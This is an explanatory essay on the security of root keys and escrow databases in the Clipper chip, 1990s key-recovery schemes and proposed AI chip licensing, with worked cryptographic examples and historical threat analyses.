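# Root keys and licensing servers as concentrated targets in key escrow and AI chip governance

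## Keys, signatures and the idea of a concentrated target

In key escrow, a third party holds a copy of all or part of someone's decryption key and may release it only under a set condition, usually a lawful wiretap order. The best-known attempt was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephone traffic that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. AI chip licensing is a newer proposal, under which the processors that train and run AI models would stop working unless their owners kept obtaining new licenses from a regulator or the manufacturer.

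Clipper concerned listening to conversations and chip licensing concerns who may use a machine, but the two schemes are built alike. In both, a very large number of devices depends on a few secret numbers, and anyone who obtains them gains a power that the scheme reserved for the authorities. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, a group of fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, made this point about escrow, warning that government access to encrypted data would create "concentrated targets that could attract bad actors". Chip licensing has not yet had the same test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, classes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical, although *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that some commercial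 products already use hardware licenses.

### Encryption and signatures

In secret-key encryption the sender and the receiver share one key. Suppose the message is MEET and the key is 3141. The sender moves each letter forward in the alphabet by the matching digit, which gives PFIU, and the receiver moves the letters back by the same digits. If the sender repeats those four digits through a long message, an eavesdropper who knows the method can try the 10,000 possible keys until readable text appears. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible keys, too many to try.

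A digital signature hides nothing. It shows who approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer has two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows the link. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3), the private key 7 and the message the number 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A checker with only the public key raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33, gets the remainder 4 and sees that it matches the message. If someone changes the message to 5 and leaves the signature alone, the calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. (Real systems sign a short digest of the message, which the checker recomputes with the same function, as NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* lays down.)

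Anyone can break the toy example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11 and using those factors to work out the 7. Real keys use numbers far too long to factor this way. Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), estimate that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, a number with more than 600 decimal digits, would take about 2<sup>112</sup> operations. They add that an adversary may spend less time and money by penetrating or subverting the system that holds the key. So for most keys, the practical question is who keeps them and how.

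Paired keys can also be used for encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. In many escrow proposals, the sender's device encrypts the message with a fresh secret key and attaches two copies of that key, one encrypted with the recipient's public key and one with an escrow agent's. Anyone who holds the escrow agent's private key can then decrypt every message ever sent this way.

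### Chains of trust

A signature check works only if the checker has the right public key, so device makers fix one in the hardware at the factory. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, an iPhone's processor starts by running code that was written to read-only memory during fabrication. This code contains Apple's root public key and uses it to check the signature on the bootloader, the next program to run. The bootloader then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a check fails, the phone enters a recovery mode and the owner has to restore it over a cable.

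The root key is the private key that matches the fixed public key. Devices accept it without further proof because there is no higher key to check it against. Its owner can leave everyday signing to the holder of a second key by signing a certificate, a short statement that the second public key belongs to a certain party and is valid for a certain purpose and period. When a device receives new firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware), it checks the firmware against the second public key and the certificate against the root public key in its own memory. Organisations that issue certificates to others are called certificate authorities.

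A chain can also run through the firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes to license existing AI chips through a software update, with the regulator's public key inside firmware that the chip maker signs. A thief could then either steal the regulator's private key and sign licenses, or steal the chip maker's firmware-signing key and sign firmware that doesn't require a license.

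### A stolen secret and a stolen authority

An escrowed key decrypts messages, so anyone who steals it can read what people have said. A signing key authenticates commands to devices. A thief can't use it to read messages, but can use it to sign commands that devices will accept, such as to install particular firmware or run for another 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles.

Cryptographers made a similar distinction during the debate over Clipper and its successors. In *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) compared a certificate authority with a key-recovery agent, a body that can rebuild users' decryption keys. They wrote that stealing the certificate authority's key does direct damage only by allowing forged certificates, while stealing the recovery agent's secrets may expose every user's secrets. Ranking the recovery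 agent as the greater risk is sound for confidentiality but applies poorly to chips, because a forged license is itself what the thief wants, while a certificate forger still has to impersonate somebody.

The same report held that nobody needs to recover a lost signing key, because the owner can revoke it and get a new one. This is true for a person who signs contracts, but not when the matching public key is permanently built into a chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes wiring the public key into each chip's circuits, and so counts destroying every copy of the private key as an attack that would permanently disable the chips.

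Many current systems use authenticated encryption, in which a single key both encrypts a message and authenticates its origin. As Abelson and colleagues pointed out in 2015, an escrow agent who holds such a key can forge messages as well as read them. A thief who steals the key can do the same. A signing key doesn't by itself let a thief read messages, provided its owner follows Barker and Barker's recommendation to use each key for only one purpose. But malicious firmware signed with that key could still copy out any data the chip handles.

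### What a new key can repair

Suppose an eavesdropper records a company's encrypted calls from January onward and steals the escrow agent's key in June, and the company and the agent discover the theft in July and change keys. The new keys protect later calls, but the old key still decrypts the recordings, and nobody can re-encrypt them because they are on the eavesdropper's own disks. This is why Abelson and colleagues called such a loss permanent in 2015. The damage is limited, since the thief also needs the recordings and some of the information in them loses its sensitivity over time. Barker and Barker give ten minutes, ten days and ten years as examples of how long information may need protection.

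Forward secrecy is a defense against this kind of theft. Two devices agree on a new key for each conversation and delete it at the end, so a thief who breaks in later finds no key that can decrypt old recordings. Escrow is incompatible with forward secrecy because the police may bring a court order months after a call, and a key that can decrypt the call must still exist then.

The owner of a stolen signing key can do more to limit the damage, because forged orders don't work on a device that no longer accepts the key. The owner can rotate the key, which means replacing it so that devices stop accepting the old one, or revoke it, which means announcing that it is invalid before its planned end. Certificate authorities, for example, publish signed lists of the certificates they have withdrawn. Owners can also rotate keys on a schedule. Barker and Barker suggest using a private signature key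 for at most about one to three years and then destroying it. But the thief's copy still works until devices stop accepting the matching public key, which often stays in service longer so that people can check old signatures.

Getting devices to stop trusting a compromised key is the hard part, because the instruction has to reach them and they must be unable to return to older software afterward. Petrie's firmware design prevents that return with a counter that can only go up and that records the oldest firmware version the chip will run. He concedes that one flawed but properly signed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out. A stolen key presents the same difficulty. Most phone owners want the repair, but someone who runs smuggled chips on forged licenses will try hard to avoid it.

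The repair also needs a sound key further up the chain, which the owner can use to vouch for the replacement. The root key has no key above it, so if it is stolen, devices cannot tell the owner's replacement from the thief's. Barker and Barker note that when a root certificate authority's key is stolen, every user must install a new trust anchor, the public key from which all checking starts. This usually involves expensive physical procedures, which they think may justify elaborate precautions beforehand. If the public key is wired into the chip, as in Petrie's later design, installing a new one could mean buying new chips, unless the designers had also wired in a spare key and a way to disable the first.

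Even prompt revocation doesn't undo what the thief has already done. It can stop a group's next training run, but it cannot remove an AI model the group has already trained using forged licenses. Revocation also affects honest users. Barker and Barker describe a recipient who gets a signed message on day 1 and later learns that a thief obtained the signing key on day 15. The recipient can still trust the message if its storage since day 1, or a trusted timestamp, shows that it predates the theft. A chip has no such evidence of when a license was signed, so a regulator that revoked a license-signing key would have to quickly issue new licenses to all its legitimate customers, or their chips would stop along with the thief's.

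### What makes a target concentrated

A concentrated target is a key, database or server whose compromise affects every device or user that depends on it. It is more concentrated when a compromise would affect more devices, last longer or be harder to notice. These properties describe the damage a theft would do, but that damage also affects how likely a theft is. Abelson and colleagues argued in 1998 that large stores of keys are more likely to be worth the cost and risk of an attack.

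How many devices depend on one key is partly a design choice. The 1998 report described a recovery agent with a single key for all its users as a global single point of failure. It suggested separate keys for separate users, though these would have to be created and distributed. Petrie proposes something similar for chips, with a different license-signing key for each batch. If a million chips, the figure he uses to estimate how many licenses such a system would issue, were split into a hundred equal batches, a thief who stole one key would get 10,000 chips instead of all of them. That is a great improvement, but it is still unauthorized use on the scale his design aims to prevent. The lawful holder of a key also has more power when more devices depend on it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states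 would refuse to depend on chips that one foreign authority could turn off.

The harm from a stolen key lasts for different periods depending on the kind of key. A stolen decryption key exposes every recording that the thief has or can get, including those made before the theft, and the harm continues until none of the contents matter. A stolen signing key is useful to the thief from the day of the theft until devices reject it, and the average time this takes can mislead. Suppose the owner notices the theft after 90 days and has updated 95 percent of a million chips by day 120. The other 50,000 will continue to accept the thief's orders, possibly for as long as the chips work, and they probably include the ones the thief cares about.

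The owner of a key may not notice that someone has copied it, because the original stays where it was. Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst kind, and it is the kind to expect with a decryption key, since the thief can read the recordings on a private computer without changing anything elsewhere. A forged signature has to reach a device, where it may leave a trace, such as a license that nobody issued. The device cannot recognize the forgery, because a signature made with a stolen key passes the same check as a genuine one, so somebody has to compare what the devices accepted with a record of what the owner signed. In offline licensing, where the chip checks licenses itself without a live connection, this comparison has to wait for an inspection or an attestation, a signed report from the chip about its own state. Petrie's firmware proposal would have regulators demand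 attestations of used licenses before issuing more, to guard against hoarding. These reports might also reveal forged licenses among customers who still apply for real ones, but a smuggler with the stolen key has no reason to apply.

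## How the Clipper chip's keys were made, split and stored

Every Clipper chip had its own serial number and secret unit key, and the list matching the two was the scheme's concentrated target. In February 1993, two months before the public announcement, the director of the FBI described this danger in *Clipper Encryption*, a briefing paper for the White House that the government later released with long passages blacked out (Sessions, 1993). He wrote that the list would give access to every device the chip secured. If the list were lost, the police would have no access, and if it were compromised, people without a warrant could gain access. To address this, the designers divided each unit key between two agencies so that neither could use its part alone.

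*Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, describes the system as it worked in June 1994. Denning had reviewed the design for the government as an outside expert and Smid managed the escrow program at NIST, so neither was a detached observer. The system was still small. *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (Oldehoeft 1994) dates the first programming of a chip to October 1993 and reports that 17,000 chips had escrowed keys by March 1994.

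### The access field

When two people with Clipper telephones start a secure call, their devices agree on a new 80-bit session key, KS. The chips encrypt the speech with that key, using Skipjack, a then-secret cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA). Each chip also sends a 128-bit message called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It builds the field in three steps:

1. It encrypts the session key with its unit key, KU, which gives 80 bits.
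2. It adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum.
3. It encrypts all 128 bits with the family key, KF, which is the same in every chip.

In symbols, the field is E<sub>KF</sub>[E<sub>KU</sub>(KS), serial number, checksum]. The unit key (KU) decrypts the session key (KS) of every call the chip makes, but isn't used to encrypt the speech itself. The family key (KF) lets the police read the serial number, which identifies the unit key they need to request. They need both keys to recover the session key.

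The checksum lets the receiving chip reject a false field. Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found that a user could try made-up fields on a prototype card until the card accepted one, and then send email that the police could not open. Denning and Smid put the search time at about 42 minutes. The search would have taken longer under an earlier layout, which had a 25-bit serial number and a 23-bit checksum, according to *Clipper Chip Technology*, a fact sheet dated April 30, 1993. Moving seven bits from the checksum to the serial number raised the number of chips the scheme could cover from about 34 million to 4.3 billion, but it also cut Blaze's search by a factor of 128.

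### A programming session

VLSI Technology manufactured the chips blank. Another company, Mykotronx, programmed them in batches in the kind of secure room the US government uses for its most sensitive intelligence.

Before each programming session, each escrow agent prepared two random values, a seed and a "key number". To generate them, an officer typed on a PC, and software hashed the keystrokes, their timing and the current time, then fed the result to a random number generator on a smart card. The officers sealed the values in numbered, tamper-detecting packages and carried them to the programming room. At least one officer from each agent had to stay in the room throughout. If either agent had no officer there, everyone had to leave, and nobody could reopen the room without an officer from each agent.

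In the room, a workstation first joined the two halves of the family key and combined the two key numbers into a key for encrypting the escrowed parts. It then mixed both seeds with characters the officers typed, and used the mixture to generate two 80-bit numbers for each chip, the unit key and the first escrowed part (KU1). It calculated the second part (KU2) from these two numbers. A programming device wrote the unit key, the serial number and the family key into each chip, at about 120 chips an hour.

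The workstation encrypted the two parts and wrote them to separate sets of floppy disks, four copies of each. At the end, the officers ran a program to erase the keys from the machine, locked its hard disks in a safe in the room, and left with the floppy disks.

Three days after the chip was announced, *The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993) described an earlier version of the procedure that depended on fewer secrets. A laptop calculated all the unit keys for a session, about 300, by encrypting the chips' serial numbers with the two agents' 80-bit seeds. The seeds were the only secret inputs apart from the cipher, so anyone who knew the method and kept both seeds, 20 bytes in all, could have recalculated the keys at any time. The typed characters in the later version prevented this, provided nobody recorded them. Two members of the public complained that the method for generating unit keys was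 too predictable. The reply in NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) defended the cipher and did not discuss how the keys were generated.

### Splitting a key with XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a unit key had only eight bits, 10110010, and the random first part, KU1, was 01101100. Comparing them place by place gives the second part:

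| | |
|---|---|
| KU | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| KU1 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 |
| KU2 = KU XOR KU1 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |

XOR is its own inverse, so anyone with both parts can XOR them to recover the key: KU = KU1 XOR KU2.

KU1 alone reveals nothing about the key. If the key were 00000000, KU2 would be 01101100, and if it were 11111111, KU2 would be 10010011. Each of the 256 possible keys corresponds to a different value of KU2, so someone who has only KU1 has no reason to prefer any of them. KU2 alone reveals nothing either, because KU1 was random. When a Senate subcommittee asked how secure a chip would be if someone got half its key, NIST (1994) answered that one component gives no information about the unit key. That is correct as long as the generator's output was unpredictable.

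Giving each agent 40 bits of the key would have been much weaker than splitting it by XOR. *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), a report by five outside experts whom the government invited to examine the cipher, gave a speed of about 89,000 encryptions a second on one processor of a Cray supercomputer. At that speed, a thief with one 40-bit half could try every possible value of the other half in about 143 days. A thief with one XOR part would still have to find all 80 bits, which the reviewers estimated would take more than 400 billion years.

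### The two escrow agents and their disks

In the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), Janet Reno named two executive branch agencies as the escrow agents, NIST in the Department of Commerce and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury. In public comments, ten industry organizations and 199 individuals had worried that the system might infringe individual rights, and some of them objected that the government could not act as an independent escrow agent. NIST replied that the technical benefits of the standard did not depend on who held the key parts. By June 1994 a government working group was looking for alternative agents outside the Cabinet departments.

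Each agent put two copies of its disks in its main storage site and two in a backup site, in safes that took two people to open. The spare copies protected the police against losing the keys, but they also gave thieves more disks to steal. The key parts on the disks were encrypted, and decrypting either agent's disks required the key numbers of both. This helped if a disk went missing in transit. It would have helped less against someone who got into both agents' safes, because the agents kept their key numbers in safes at the same sites as the disks.

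Each escrow agent's key parts took up little storage, even for many chips. An 80-bit part is 10 bytes, so one agent's parts for a million chips would fill about 10 megabytes, or 14 with a 32-bit serial number beside each. That would have fitted on ten floppy disks in 1994. One agent's parts for the first 17,000 chips came to 170 kilobytes.

### Release under a warrant

Police with a court order to tap a suspect's telephone take the order to the telephone company, which routes the calls to a monitoring site. If the calls sound encrypted, an officer passes them through a decrypt processor, a PC with a special circuit board that already contains the family key. The processor decrypts the access fields and displays the serial numbers of the chips at both ends. The police need only one chip's unit key, because both directions of a call use the same session key.

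The police then send each escrow agent a certification. It identifies the agency and the people involved, the legal authority for the tap and its end date, and the serial numbers of the chip and the decrypt processor. A government attorney must confirm that the tap is lawful. Two officers from each agent take the encrypted parts for that chip from the safe and carry them, with the key numbers, to the monitoring site. They check the processor's serial number, load their disks and enter the tap's end date. The processor joins the parts into the unit key, which decrypts each call's session key, including those of calls the police recorded while they waited. The officers destroy the disks holding the chip's two parts and take the key numbers back with them.

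When the authorization ran out, the police had to order the processor to erase the unit key, and an authenticated confirmation went to both agents. If no confirmation arrived in time, the agents were to report this to the Department of Justice. In 1994 a person still had to give the erase command, but Denning and Smid expected a later version to erase keys automatically and to make decryption possible within two hours of a valid request.

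Splitting the key gave little protection against a false request, because both agents acted on the same certification. They received a docket number or similar reference, and the rules did not require them to see the court order. Detweiler (1993), in *Key Escrow Procedures*, posted a draft of the rules to a mailing list. Under the draft, the agents would release their parts for a federal criminal wiretap when they received an investigative agency's certification, and the attorney's written confirmation would follow "as soon thereafter as practicable". A dishonest investigator who could produce one convincing certification might have obtained both parts. Later checks by the Department of Justice could have exposed this, but only after the investigator had listened to the calls.

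Clipper users had little recourse under the draft, because a breach of the procedures was not grounds for excluding lawfully acquired wiretap evidence from a defendant's case. According to an account of a briefing for congressional staff, which Detweiler posted with the draft, officials admitted that the arrangement was not really an escrow, because the agents would owe no duties to Clipper users. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that, in ordinary usage, an escrow agent has legal obligations and the parties can see the terms.

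### Where a thief could find a whole key

Splitting a unit key protected it only while the escrow agents held the parts in their safes. The complete key existed when the workstation made it, inside the chip for as long as the chip existed, and during any wiretap.

| Place | Secrets there | What a thief would have gained |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's safes | One encrypted part of every unit key, and that agent's key numbers | Nothing usable |
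| Both agents' safes | Both parts and both sets of key numbers | Every unit key, though reading calls also took the family key |
| Programming equipment | Whole unit keys and the family key, during a session | The means to read calls from every chip programmed while the thief was copying |
| A chip | Its own unit key, the family key and the cipher | That telephone's calls, and the family key for all chips |
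| A decrypt processor | The family key, and the unit keys of current targets | The targets' calls, and the serial numbers in any call the thief intercepted |
| Both halves of the family key | The family key | The serial numbers in any call the thief intercepted |

The programming equipment was the most valuable place to attack. At 120 chips an hour, the first 17,000 chips took about 142 hours to program. A hidden program that copied the workstation's output during those hours would have collected the family key and every unit key, without anyone opening a safe. To reduce this risk, the officers used the machines only for escrow work, and wiped their disks and installed factory-sealed software before first use. They wiped and reinstalled a machine again if they ever lost control of it. These precautions would not have stopped an insider who altered the key-generating program, so the designers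 relied on a board that had to approve every change to the software.

The key had to be whole in the workstation partly because the chip's memory accepted only one programming session, so the two escrow agents couldn't each enter a part on separate occasions. Under NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), each agent was supposed to generate its own part independently, a rule NIST had added at the request of a member of the public. In practice, one workstation made both parts from pooled seeds. Another commenter objected that the chip did not truly enforce two-party control. NIST conceded that such enforcement had not been one of the original design criteria, said that administrative controls would have to provide two-party control, and suggested that future chips could add the feature.

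A thief could also buy a Clipper telephone and take the chip apart. According to an estimate in the same document, the chip would resist specialized laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million for one to four years. That is a lot to pay for one telephone's unit key, but the laboratory would also get the family key, which all Clipper telephones shared.

The family key may have been more useful to a thief than NIST suggested to the Senate. NIST said that a thief who worked out how to use the key would learn only the serial numbers of the devices on a call. Even that would let an eavesdropper recognize the same telephone on different lines and see which devices called each other. Denning and Smid also mentioned a more serious use. Someone who knew the family key, the cipher and the method for building the access field could make telephones that worked with genuine Clipper devices but gave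 the police nothing. A laboratory that fully reverse-engineered one chip would have had all three. Such telephones would not have exposed honest users' calls, but they would have defeated the purpose of the escrow.

To protect the family key, the designers split it into halves held by two groups, which NIST identified as the Department of Justice and the FBI. When the programming room went into production, one copy of each half went there by overnight mail. These copies then stayed in a single locked box, inside a safe that officers of the two escrow agents had to open together. Every decrypt processor also had to contain the key. NIST expected there to be few of these processors at first, kept centrally by the FBI, and more as the number of Clipper telephones and wiretaps grew.

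### Why a stolen unit key meant a new chip

A company that suspected someone had stolen its chip's unit key could not change the key. Choosing a new session key for every call did not help either, since the unit key could decrypt all of them. An industry organization pointed out in the public comments that disclosing a unit key could expose everything the device had encrypted or ever would. NIST answered that controlling the unit key was a matter for escrow procedures, outside the scope of the standard, and that future designs could include technical limits.

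The Senate subcommittee asked if there was a way to re-key a compromised chip. NIST said there was none, because if a chip could accept a new unit key, users might install their own keys and defeat the access field. A compromised chip therefore had to be replaced with new hardware. The subcommittee had also asked how a buyer could tell whether someone had already compromised a chip's keys, and NIST did not offer a way in its answer.

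NIST did not count a lawful release as a compromise, because the police could no longer decrypt calls after the wiretap ended. But the key in the chip stayed the same after the processor erased its copy, so any other copy made during the wiretap would have decrypted both sides of that telephone's calls until the owner threw the chip away.

Replacing one user's chip was affordable. *Clipper Chip Technology* gives a price of $26 for a programmed chip in April 1993, and Sessions expected the government to pay about $1,000 for the AT&T telephone device that would contain it. If a thief had taken the whole list, every owner would have needed a new chip. A million chips would have cost $26 million at the 1993 price, plus the cost of fitting them. At 120 chips an hour, one programming device would have taken more than 11 months of continuous work to program them.

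### Costs, comments and untested safeguards

NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The running cost would be $16 per chip each year if spread over a million chips, the same as the 1993 price of an unprogrammed chip. Spread over the 17,000 chips of early 1994, it would be more than $900 per chip each year.

The proposal had drawn comments from 22 government organizations, 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals, and nearly all those from industry and individuals opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, so fewer people had worked out their own objections than the totals suggest. Many commenters complained that the government had asked for opinions before naming the escrow agents or publishing their procedures. Some added that the system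 would not be secure if nobody protected the keys. NIST agreed that the key parts needed strict security, but said that the procedures for it, which already existed, were beyond the scope of the rule on which it had sought comments.

In June 1994 the senators asked whether using the same family and unit keys for years would make a compromise more likely. NIST said no, citing tight control of access, encryption of the stored parts and extensive audits, and thought it very unlikely that long use would harm users' security. These measures make theft harder in any given year, but if some risk remains each year, a key used for ten years is still more likely to be stolen than one replaced after a year.

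Oldehoeft noted in June 1994 that the escrow agents had not yet released any key parts, so the safeguards were untested in a real case. Brickell and colleagues had found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher, but they stressed that the security of calls also depended on protecting the keys held in the chips, by the escrow agents and by the police. They put off judging the whole system because the escrow arrangements were still being designed. A year after that review, Denning and Smid listed the safeguards in detail but said they were not assessing how well these would work.

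## Key-recovery databases and the theft of stored secrets

Many companies disliked having Clipper's two government agencies hold their keys. According to Oldehoeft, a speaker for the equipment maker Tandem/Atalla said at NIST's June 1994 workshop that commercial banks would not accept government control of escrow. Over the next four years, the Clinton administration still wanted police access but proposed private custodians for the keys, and it used export licenses to get software companies to cooperate.

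NIST's *Export Criteria Discussion Draft* (1995) proposed letting companies export encryption software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved escrow agents held the keys needed to decrypt. The Bureau of Export Administration's rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), widened the choice of who could hold the keys. A recovery agent could be a commercial firm, the exporter, or a structurally independent unit within the customer's own organization. For two years, companies could also export 56-bit products with no recovery feature if they committed to building or selling products that had one.

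### Stored user keys and master keys

*Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* (Denning, 1997) collected designs that companies and academics had proposed. In some, the agents stored users' keys, as Clipper's agents had. Bankers Trust's SecureKEES, for example, split each employee's private encryption key among commercial agents the employer chose. Each message's header contained its session key, encrypted under the sender's public key and under the receiver's, so anyone who reassembled either person's private key could read the message.

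Other designs stored no user keys at all. In Commercial Key Escrow, from the company Trusted Information Systems (TIS), a data recovery center made one pair of master keys and gave the public one to every user. The user's software encrypted each session key (KS) and the user's index number (UI) with that public key, and attached the result to the message with the center's identifier (CI):

DRF = E<sub>DRCpub</sub>(KS, UI) || CI

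DRF stands for data recovery field, and the two bars mean that one item follows the other. To recover a message, its owner or the police sent the field to the center, which decrypted it with the master private key and returned the session key.

The toy RSA numbers from the discussion of signatures show how this works. The center's public key is (33, 3) and its private key is 7. Alice's session key is 4, so her software raises 4 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and attaches the remainder, 31, to her message. Bob's session key is 5, and his software attaches 26. The center raises 31 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, then does the same with 26 and gets 5. The center has registered Alice and Bob as users but has never stored a key belonging to either of them, and it can open both messages with its one private key.

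Replacing a database of users' private keys with one master key leaves a thief much less to copy. For a million users with 1,024-bit private keys, the database would fill about 128 megabytes. A master private key of the same length takes up 128 bytes, or 256 hexadecimal characters, which a clerk could copy onto a sheet of paper. A stolen master key would also stay useful longer. A stolen database is useless against people who enroll after the theft or have since changed their keys, but the master key opens their messages too, until the center replaces it and every user's software has the new public key.

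The master-key design had advantages. Users never had to send their private keys to anyone, so nobody could intercept them. The center could release the key to one document without exposing the rest of that user's files, and a 128-byte key is easier to protect than a database that changes daily. But Abelson and colleagues, in the 1997 edition of their report on key recovery, called it "among the worst possible designs from a robustness point of view" and noted that several commercial products worked almost exactly this way. The center has to use the private key for every recovery, which exposes it more often. Even without the private key, an attacker could distribute a false public key, so that users' software would encrypt every session key for the attacker.

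Some designers divided the master key. In another TIS scheme, the sender split each session key into two parts by XOR and encrypted each part for a different agent, so a thief needed two private keys. RSA Secure, a file encryption product, could split an organization's master key among up to eight trustees, a chosen number of whom were needed to decrypt. But according to Denning, the organization's system administrator generated that key, so one person's computer held all of it at the start, much as Clipper's programming workstation had.

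### What an agent had to promise

NIST's *Key Escrow Agent Criteria* (1995), a draft of twenty points, listed what the government would expect of a private escrow agent. The agent had to ensure that the failure of one person, procedure or mechanism could not expose a key, for example by splitting keys or requiring two people to handle them. It had to keep at least two copies of every key in separate places, authenticate each request, and record every request, release, database change and administrator's login for auditors. It also had to keep each key for as long as an investigation might need it.

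Several points required the agent to have insurance against errors and omissions, a credit report, and at least one employee with a Secret clearance to handle classified requests. For products sold in the United States, foreigners could not own more than a quarter of the agent's stock. If the agent closed, it had to transfer its equipment and data to another approved agent, so users' keys would remain in storage even after the company they had chosen to trust was gone.

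None of the twenty points limited how many users one agent could serve or required an agent to tell users that their keys had been stolen. The 1996 rule required prompt notice of a compromise to the Bureau of Export Administration, but not to users. It also let agents leave stored keys unencrypted if they took other reasonable measures to limit access, such as locking the doors. The rule gave agents two hours to hand over keys, whereas the draft had called for them in "a timely fashion".

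The Bureau of Export Administration received comments on these terms from 45 parties, and its *Encryption Items* (1998), published that September, reported that many of the parties found the criteria too bureaucratic and legalistic. On December 31 a further rule, also titled *Encryption Items* (1998), removed the requirements for recovery agents and let companies sell strong encryption without any recovery feature to several industries abroad. The large commercial recovery centers that the policy envisioned were therefore never tested on how well they could guard their keys.

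### The objections of 1997

Abelson and colleagues based their argument on what police would require of any key-recovery scheme, rather than on flaws in particular products. Any scheme would have to give police access to calls as well as stored files, within two hours, at any time of day, and without the user's knowledge. Splitting keys or changing the custodian would not change these requirements.

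Without key recovery, an eavesdropper who wants the plaintext, the readable message, has to break the cipher or break into the sender's or recipient's system. Key recovery adds another way in. A company that loses the key to its own accounts can ask its staff who needs the key and why, but the designers of a government scheme have to hide each request from the user, who is the person most likely to notice something wrong.

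Greed, ideology or blackmail could lead the agent's employees to misuse this path, and they wouldn't need to break any technical protection to do so. The report noted that many people in sensitive positions had betrayed their employers, and argued that there was no reason to expect better of recovery agents. It gave no rate for such betrayals, so its argument establishes that the danger exists but not how large it is.

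The agents' stores of keys would also attract outsiders. Each message would have to include information about where its key could be recovered, which the report compared to a road map, and outsiders could use this information to choose a target. Splitting a key would reduce the danger but at least double the agents' costs, because each part is usually as long as the whole key. The police would still need a fast system to join the parts, and a thief could attack that system or steal the joined key.

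The last objection was scale. The report cited more than 800 encryption products and over 17,000 American law enforcement agencies, and projected 100 million internet users by 2000 and hundreds of billions of session keys. For every request, an agent would have to check the officer, the court order, the target and the dates, then recover the key, format it, send it securely and log the release, all within two hours. An officer's electronic identification would also depend on a key, and anyone who stole that key, or recovered it through the system, could forge requests for other keys.

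How much the scale matters depends on how often police would request keys. American judges authorized about 1,150 wiretaps in criminal cases in 1996. If agents wrongly released one key in every thousand requests, that volume would lead to about one wrongful release a year. But if each of the 17,000 agencies made ten requests a year, for stored files and email as well as calls, the same error rate would lead to 170. The report's figures cover potential rather than actual users, so they are better evidence of the system's complexity than of any particular number of thefts.

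Abelson and colleagues conceded that it might be possible to run a particular escrow system fairly securely, but at tremendous cost to its users. They thought a worldwide system that was at once secure, fast and affordable was beyond the field's experience.

### The NSA's list of adversaries

In February 1998 an NSA analyst reached some of the same conclusions from inside the government. NSA's *Threat and Vulnerability Model for Key Recovery* (1998) was written for an advisory committee that was drafting a federal standard for key recovery, and it rated four kinds of adversary:

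| Adversary | Money and resources | Access to the system | Tolerance for risk | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest user | Low | High | High | Avoid key recovery |
| Spies, organized crime, hackers | High | Low | High | Read users' messages |
| Dishonest recovery staff | Low | High | Low | Personal gain |
| Dishonest law enforcement officer | Medium | Medium | Medium | Read messages without authority |

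The analyst considered a dishonest employee of the recovery center the most formidable threat, though one who might lack the motive or the nerve. Such an employee usually couldn't collect the victim's messages and would be more likely to sell access to someone who could. The model has organized crime, foreign intelligence and hackers using their money to buy an insider, so Nextgov's *NSA report details risks of key-recovery technology* (1998) is too reassuring when it reports that these groups posed a low risk because they lacked access. The model also describes the recovery center as a lucrative target for them, since one successful theft there would expose every user.

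The model's main remedy was to split the service between two independent agents, so that one bribed employee could not release a whole key. This would do little to stop a dishonest police officer, whose best method, in the analyst's view, was to ask for the key. The officer could add a name to a genuine request or invent an authorization, and both agents would then act on the same false document, as Clipper's agents might have done.

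The NSA itself drew a milder conclusion. In a statement quoted by Nextgov, it said a key-recovery system would face "minimal risk" if its builders took account of the listed threats and applied the right countermeasures. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International and one of Abelson's co-authors, replied that only a complete air gap between the recovery systems and the rest of the world would reduce the risks, and that any government access would make the systems vulnerable again. They disagreed because the NSA was describing a well-designed and well-run system, while Neumann was judging the operating systems and networks that agents would have to use. In *Response to Questions on crypto hearing 9 July 1997*, he had already predicted that recovery systems built on such foundations would be compromised without anyone noticing.

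### What the defenders replied

Defenders of key recovery answered that companies were already doing it. Denning and Branstad (1996) noted in *A Taxonomy for Key Escrow Encryption Systems* that the practice was also called key backup or key archiving. At the 1994 workshop, a speaker for the software company Fischer International said it had offered key escrow for a decade, including sharing keys among several people, because customers feared losing their encryption keys. Speaking for the government, Litt (1997) told Congress in *Testimony of Robert S. Litt Deputy Assistant Attorney General Concerning Encryption* that a global recovery system could balance privacy, public safety and commerce, and that much of the world was coming to agree.

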